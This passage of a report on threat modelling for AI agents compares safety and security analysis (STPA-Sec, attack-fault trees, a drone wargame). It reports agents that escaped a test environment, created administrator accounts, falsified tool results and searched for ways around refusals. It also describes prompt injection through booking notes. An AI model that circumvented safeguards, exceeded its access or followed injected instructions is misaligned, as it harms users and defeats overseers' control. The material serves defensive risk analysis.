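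The remedies are tasks that the agent can finish, accurate feedback, and alarms that reach someone with the authority to stop the work. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it had already studied the incident when it made that claim.

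Australia may write a similar idea into law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government is considering an offence of failure to prevent serious harm by AI models. Liability would depend on what the company did, not on what the agent intended.

But a control diagram shows only the links its designers know about. OpenAI's agents built their own communication channel and created administrator accounts, so the real system no longer matched any diagram drawn before the test. Analysts can include such changes as scenarios only if they suspect an agent might make them. The systems view also doesn't cover how strong each barrier has to be.

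### Does the agent search for a way past an obstacle?

The disagreement between these views depends mostly on this question. An agent can search for a way around an obstacle without being hostile. The PocketOS agent looked for another credential after a login problem, and the Medicare agent found another way to its data after a refusal. If an agent does search, estimates that assume failures are random can be badly wrong.

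Suppose a barrier has a weakness that one call in 1,000 would happen to hit. An agent that makes a single stray call has a 0.1% chance of getting through. If it responds to each refusal by trying something else, its chance after *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which reaches about 63% after 1,000 tries.

Extra barriers also help less than the random-failure model suggests. With two such barriers, a stray call has to hit both weaknesses at once, so the model multiplies the difficulties and predicts a million calls on average. An agent that keeps its progress can pass the barriers one at a time, which takes about 1,000 tries for each barrier, or 2,000 in all. A group of 1,200 agents that shared every discovery would need fewer than two tries per agent.

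In these calculations, each try still succeeds or fails by chance. A capable agent learns from its failures, so it may need far fewer tries. But if a barrier has no weakness the agent can find, more tries won't help. A team facing an agent that searches for weaknesses therefore has to find out whether such a weakness exists, which it can't infer from a low rate of accidental failures.

An agent that searches for ways to finish its task may even destroy a safeguard. Suppose the cloud provider refuses to delete any volume that still has backups. If the maintenance agent picks the production volume by mistake and stops when the provider refuses, the bookings are safe. If it looks for a way around the refusal, it might delete the backups first and then the volume. The fault tree gave the backups a 1 in 100 chance of failing, based on ordinary faults. That figure would not apply here, because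 the agent would be destroying the backups to get the volume deleted.

In the original mistaken deletion, the agent doesn't search for a workaround, because nothing blocks it. Failure rates from realistic tests are still useful for errors of that kind. The same agent may need a failure-rate estimate for jobs that go smoothly and a different analysis for jobs where it meets an obstacle.

### Evidence that would separate the views

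Researchers could change one feature of a test at a time and see what happens to the number of break-ins.

| Change | Result | View it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Make an impossible task solvable | Break-ins stay as common | Faulty component |
| Close the route that worked | The agent finds another | Any view except faulty component |
| Add a clear rule against leaving the test | Break-ins fall sharply | Careless insider |
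| Indicate that no person will read the logs | Break-ins or concealment increase | Adversary |
| Let the agent report that a task is impossible | Break-ins fall sharply | Badly constrained system |
| Use a different model in the same environment | Break-ins stay as common | Badly constrained system |

None of these results would be decisive, since a careless employee, for example, would also welcome a way to report an impossible job. Together, the results would show whether obstacles trigger a search and what restrains it.

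The existing evidence suggests that the research model, at least, was searching. Break-in attempts were concentrated around unsolved tasks. After OpenAI closed their first routes out in early July, the agents found a new one within days of the restart. But the research model had been in training while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so it may have been repeating a habit as well as searching afresh.

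The large drop with OpenAI's product set-up shows that the behaviour depends on conditions. However, OpenAI changed the instructions and the surrounding program together, so the result does not show which change caused the drop. Kimi K3's response to the written rule in the continuation audits suggests that the right model of an agent may also differ between language models.

Investigations of real incidents could help more than they have so far. The Decoder reports that METR's proposals for them include checking whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep the records investigators need, and treats an agent's written reasoning as a useful clue to causes.

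Investigators must also be able to trust those records. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. However, Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. All were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

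## Should safety and security be analysed together?

The booking company could lose its production database because the agent deletes the wrong volume, or because a guest hides an instruction to delete it in a booking note. One team could study both problems, or a safety analyst could study the mistake while a security engineer studies the attack.

In the position paper *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, which reports no experiment, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that anyone who manages AI risk has to cover both safety and security. They distinguish the two by intent and by what needs protecting, which is the outside world for safety and the system itself for security. If a policy mentions only "AI safety", some readers will assume that it includes attacks and others will not, so nobody may deal with them. Similarly, medical device manufacturers already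 had a framework for managing safety risks, but the US Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity.

A threat model can cover both safety and security but analyse them separately. Qi and colleagues want people to keep the two aims distinct so that neither is overlooked. Researchers are still working out the boundary. The agenda for *Securing AI Systems* (2026), a US National Academies meeting held in April, included a session on how AI security differs from AI safety and from ordinary cybersecurity. Other researchers have applied joint methods to systems with AI parts, including medical devices in *SAMD* (2026) and mission systems in *A STORM-AI Primer with an Operationally Representative Example* (2026).

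### The case for a joint analysis

The hotels lose the same bookings whether the agent made a mistake or followed a guest's instruction, so separate safety and security teams would list much the same losses and draw much the same diagram of the system. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) applies this idea to an AI data centre that has to withstand a hostile state. It contrasts a strategy that starts from goals and losses with tactics that start from threats.

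An attacker can also deliberately cause what would otherwise happen by accident. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an intruder who triggers a fire alarm because the alarm releases the door locks. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that happens by chance once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls the conditions that lead to it. If a safety analyst finds that a misleading label leads the agent to delete the wrong volume, an intruder who can edit labels could cause that deletion at will.

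Finally, a safeguard for safety can harm security, and vice versa. Kolb and colleagues use the standard example of a locked door, which keeps out burglars but traps people in a fire. They sort such interactions into four types, and the table shows how they apply to the booking company.

| Interaction | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | One requirement depends on the other | A program that blocks dangerous deletions is useful only if an intruder cannot change its rules |
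| Mutual reinforcement | A measure for one also helps the other | A token that works only on staging limits both mistakes and theft |
| Antagonism | The two conflict | Requiring two logins to restore a backup keeps thieves out but slows recovery at night |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | Clear volume names do not make the token easier or harder to steal |

Safety and security teams that work separately might each approve a sensible measure without noticing that the two measures conflict. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, warn that isolated teams find such conflicts late, when changes cost more. Working together can also save money. According to *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018), one measure sometimes makes another unnecessary, and a list of hazards helps security engineers decide what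 to protect first.

### STPA-Sec, SAHARA and attack-fault trees

Young and Leveson introduced STPA-Sec in 2013. It keeps STPA's steps and adds deliberate causes to the loss scenarios, as the table does for the booking company.

| What goes wrong | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong feedback | An engineer copies staging's settings and leaves the old label on production | An intruder relabels the production volume |
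| Late feedback | An engineer moves production after the agent has read the list | An intruder holds back updates to the list |
| Unsafe instruction | An engineer names the wrong volume | A guest hides an instruction in a booking note |
| Unexpected command | A retried call reaches a volume that has taken over an old name | A thief sends the call with a stolen token |

*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec for paying less attention to problems such as confidentiality, where the harm is to information rather than safety. The booking company's analysis lists leaked guest details as a loss, but an analyst who works through the agent's commands could still overlook a thief who reads a backup without giving the agent any command.

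SAHARA, the Security-Aware Hazard and Risk Analysis Method, comes from the car industry. It is a structured brainstorm similar to HAZOP, with extra guide words for security. Johnson and Kelly see its main advantage as having safety and security engineers in the same room, using the same terms, but say that the sessions take a lot of time to organise and rely on everyone present being competent. A related method, FMVEA, extends FMEA to cover vulnerabilities as well as failures.

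Kumar and Stoelinga's attack-fault tree puts accidents and attacks in one diagram. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) gives the example of a drone that crashes into a person. The drone may crash because a rotor is damaged, or because it leaves its planned path after a miscalculation or lost messages. An attacker can cause the lost messages by flooding the drone with traffic, so the attack tree joins the fault tree at that point.

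The arithmetic needs care, because an OR node means different things in the two kinds of tree. Suppose two branches have a 10% and a 30% chance of causing the loss. If they are independent faults, either or both may happen, so the total is

0.10 + 0.30 − (0.10 × 0.30) = 37%

If they are alternative attacks, analysts usually assume that the attacker picks the better one, which gives 30%. A team with both kinds of branch therefore has to decide which rule applies at each node.

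### One deletion with two causes

Here is an attack-fault tree for the booking company.

- **The hotels permanently lose their bookings** (AND)
  - **The provider erases the production volume** (OR)
    - **Mistake:** the agent takes the volume for an old copy of staging
    - **Attack** (AND, in this order)
      - A guest hides a deletion instruction in a booking note
      - The agent reads the note during a job
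      - The agent follows the instruction
  - **The company has no usable backup**

To cover both causes, a control has to stop the deletion whatever led to it, or keep the deletion from becoming a permanent loss.

| Control | Mistake | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Clear volume names | Makes it less likely | No effect |
| Keeping booking notes away from the agent | No effect | Blocks it |
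| A staging-only token for staging jobs | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| A provider rule against deleting a volume in use | Blocks it, unless the agent looks for a way around | Blocks it, unless the note tells the agent to detach the volume first |
| Backups that the agent cannot reach | The company can restore the bookings | The company can restore the bookings |

The staging-only token and the separate backups are the best places to start because they work the same way for both causes. The provider's rule is weaker against the attack because a guest who knows the rule can include the extra step in the note.

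Putting one set of numbers on this tree would be misleading. In the earlier fault tree, the agent deleted production by mistake in 1 of 20,000 sessions. At 20 sessions a day, that is about a 31% chance of at least one deletion in a year. The attack has no comparable rate, because it depends on whether a guest decides to try. If the agent follows a hidden instruction 10% of the time, one note has a 10% chance of working, but the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts works is 88%.

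The chance that the agent erases the backups also differs between the branches. Suppose the agent's token works on the backup account too. The earlier calculation used a 1 in 10 chance that a mistaken deletion would include the backups. A guest who wanted to destroy the bookings would tell the agent to erase the backups every time.

### The Software Engineering Institute's drone exercise

The Software Engineering Institute has recently applied STPA-Sec to systems that contain AI. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) starts from the premise that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so repairing a flaw may prevent both. The booking company's broad token and shared backups fit this claim well, but its readable booking notes fit less well because they are harmless until somebody puts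 an instruction in one.

Walsh and colleagues also criticise red teaming of generative AI for concentrating on the model instead of the whole system and for having little connection to real harm. Their source for this criticism is *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which compares 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on traditional cyber red teaming. The AI papers all described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also finds that AI red teaming focuses too narrowly on flaws in models.

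At the booking company, a red team that tested only the model might usefully measure how often it follows a hidden instruction, but the team would not learn that the token can delete production or that the backups are on the same volume. Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers take the easiest route, whichever component it goes through, in reply to the view that AI is different in kind from other software and needs its own specialists.

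Walsh and colleagues tried out STPA-Sec in a wargame about drones that guard a military base. One person supervises the drones through an AI agent. A blue team used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose defences, while a red team with incomplete knowledge of the system used a modified version to plan attacks.

Both teams listed the same four losses but prioritised them differently. The defenders put death or injury first and leaked information last, whereas the attackers put leaked information first. The teams also identified most of the same hazards, though the defenders missed the possibility that a drone becomes uncontrollable.

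The red team devised 21 attacks, of which the blue team had not anticipated 11 (52%). Ten of the 21 (48%) were at least partly successful. One attack, in which intruders disguised themselves as friendly troops, failed because the defenders' system recognised its own side by printed tags. In a simpler attack that succeeded, the attackers drew a drone away from the real threat by creating ambiguous signals, which the drones investigate automatically. An animal or a windblown sheet of plastic might also draw a drone away by accident.

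The defenders using STPA-Sec failed to anticipate over half of the attacks, so the result is more mixed than Walsh and colleagues' conclusion that the method enables defenders to anticipate attacks. The exercise also had no comparison group, and a blue team that used STRIDE, or separate safety and security analyses, might have anticipated more attacks or fewer. Some outcomes were unresolved because the teams could not tell without a practical test whether patterned patches would hide intruders from the drones' cameras.

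### The case for separate analyses

Random errors and an adapting opponent call for different mathematics. In the account Qi and colleagues give, safety work usually tries to reduce the average loss, while security work tries to reduce the worst loss that an attacker can cause. If *L*(*d*, *x*) is the loss from design *d* in situation *x*, the two aims are

safety: choose *d* to minimise the average of *L*(*d*, *x*) over ordinary situations

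security: choose *d* to minimise the maximum of *L*(*d*, *x*) over everything an attacker could do

Safety and security can favour different designs. Suppose the booking company is choosing between two programs that check deletions. Program A misses 1% of ordinary mistakes, but it approves any deletion if the agent's request contains a certain phrase. Program B misses 3% of ordinary mistakes, and no wording gets past it more than 5% of the time. Program A is better at preventing accidents but worse at stopping attackers. Qi and colleagues describe a real trade-off of this kind. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks, makes the model harder to fool but can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

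Safety and security also rely on different evidence. Testers can estimate the 1% by running ordinary sessions, but they might run thousands without using the dangerous phrase, so someone has to search for it deliberately. Security researchers also tend to discard a defence once a single attack has beaten it, even though it may still prevent many accidents. A joint review that applied the security standard to everything could therefore reject a useful, inexpensive safeguard.

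People's training and working habits are another obstacle. Johnson and Kelly write that safety engineers value openness and assume a well-meaning operator, whereas security engineers may keep information secret and assume an intelligent enemy. A public explanation of why a system is safe can show an attacker where it is weak. Johnson and Kelly also describe large, established safety teams working with a few overstretched security specialists, who can't attend every meeting. Their description comes from safety-critical industries, whereas a small software company is more likely to have someone who knows security and nobody trained in hazard analysis.

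Accountability may differ too. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company with no safeguards could be liable for harm that its model causes, but might not be if a user deliberately defeats reasonable safeguards. They stress that this area of law is unsettled. If investigators at the booking company recorded both cases only as "agent deleted volume", they would leave out details that a court might need.

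A merged review can also let one concern crowd out the other. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on language models by Touvron and colleagues and found 299 uses of the word "safety" and five of "security", none of them in a discussion of AI security. Word counts are a crude measure, but these illustrate the risk. In threat modelling, safety has mostly been the neglected concern, so adding accidents to a security team's meeting may not get them much attention.

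### What comparisons have found

There is little evidence on whether a joint analysis finds more than two separate ones. Most studies compare one joint method with another. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared three joint methods, one of which combined STPA with STPA-Sec. *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* (Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had independent teams use two methods to analyse the same design for an autonomous ship, and notes that only a few such comparisons exist. Neither study had a team that analysed safety and security separately, so neither can show whether a joint analysis finds more.

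The most relevant result comes from *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019), which again studied an autonomous boat. The researchers identified more safety risks when they analysed security first than when they analysed safety first. They also tried adding threat modelling to STPA-Sec, and the version based on data-flow diagrams worked best. This suggests that safety analysts can learn from security findings, and that a company should keep its data-flow diagram when it starts using STPA. But the study covered only one boat, and the two analyses were still separate steps.

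*Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016), a study of vehicles cited by Johnson and Kelly, found that STPA-Sec was most useful at the concept stage but could not meet all the requirements of a joint analysis on its own. Kolb and colleagues reviewed 14 ways to model safety and security together. They found mostly small examples and no large case studies, and none of the methods introduced a new way to represent how safety and security affect each other. None of these comparisons involved an agent built on a language model.

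### Separate work with shared checkpoints

Johnson and Kelly propose a compromise in which safety and security specialists do their own analyses but exchange information at agreed points. This proposal also has no test results, but it lets each group keep its own mathematics and skills while giving both a chance to spot conflicts.

The booking company could arrange the work like this:

1. Everyone agrees on the losses and draws one diagram of the system.
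2. The security engineer looks for ways to steal the token or manipulate the agent, and passes the findings to the safety analyst.
3. The safety analyst lists the agent's unsafe commands, and the security engineer works out who could trigger each one on purpose.
4. The safety analyst estimates how often mistakes happen, while the security engineer looks for weaknesses that an attacker could use repeatedly.
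5. Both review each proposed safeguard before the company adopts it.

The analysts need to repeat this exchange when the system changes. Johnson and Kelly point out that important security patches can arrive faster than a team can repeat a full joint analysis. If the company changes how its token expires, for example, the safety analyst needs to check only the jobs that an expired token could interrupt.

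In a company this small, the same engineer may have to do both analyses. She could still do them on different days, once assuming that everyone is honest and once assuming that somebody is not.
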